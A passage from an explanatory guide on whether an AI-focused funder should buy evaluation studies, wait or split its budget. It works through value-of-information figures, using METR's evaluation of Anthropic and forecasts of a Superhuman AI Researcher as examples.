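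If the 8 units lost by building capacity too late are the funder's whole budget, 1 unit is about an eighth of it, and the study is worth buying for anyone with more than about $1.7 million to allocate. Ten funders with $1 million each would therefore do well to share the cost, although the study wouldn't be worth buying for any of them alone. A funder who shared Kokotajlo's August view already had a forecast far above 38%, so the study could have helped only if a disappointing result might have brought that forecast back below 38%.

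The $215,000 doesn't include the company's consent, which is the hardest thing to get. A funder can pay for an evaluator's staff but can't make a company open its records. The terms of access also matter. METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material, so readers could tell how much they were taking on trust.

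Time is also short. METR's work at Anthropic took 78 days, and its report came out a week later. If the same work began at another company on 5 December and took as long, the report would come out on 28 February, one day before the funder has to choose. Nobody has yet negotiated the access this would require.

### When to buy, wait or hedge

A funder can work through the decision in this order:

1. List the plans, including at least one that splits the money, and find the probabilities at which the best plan changes.
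2. Calculate what perfect information would be worth. If that is less than the price of the cheapest study, choose now.
3. Read what is already public. Then, for each study that could finish in time, write down its possible results, how likely each is, and what the forecast would be afterwards. Cross out any study that couldn't change the plan.
4. Buy the study whose expected gain exceeds its full cost by the most, counting any delay as part of the cost. Recalculate after reading it, because other studies may now tell the funder less. Stop when no remaining study is worth its cost.
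5. Wait if useful evidence is coming anyway and the expected gain is greater than the cost of delay. Decide beforehand how long to wait and which results would change the plan.
6. Otherwise act on the best plan available, which will often be a hedge.

Splitting the money helps only if each programme's first grants do more good than its last ones. Suppose half the budget would achieve 70% as much as the whole budget in either programme. A funder who splits the money then loses 2.4 units if arrival is early and 1.5 if it is late. At a 38% chance of early arrival, the expected loss is 1.8 units, compared with 3.1 for putting everything into one programme. Splitting is the best plan when the chance of early arrival is between 21% and 59%.

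Being able to split the money also lowers the amount worth paying for evidence. A funder who starts at 30% and can split the money would gain only 0.4 units from the study in the Anthropic example, instead of 1, so the budget needed to justify the study rises from $1.7 million to more than $4 million.

In December 2026, our funder's probability depends mostly on which forecasters it trusts. Suppose the AI Futures Project's view implies an 85% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2031, and the typical panel expert's view implies 15%. Splitting the money is then best if the funder gives the first view between 9% and 63% of the weight. Few studies that could finish by March would move the weight from the middle of that range to either end. The funder should spend a week or two checking how each group's past forecasts turned out, ask a small panel which results would change its mind, and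 then split the money. It can pay out the capacity-building half in yearly instalments, so that it can redirect what is left if another company lets evaluators in.
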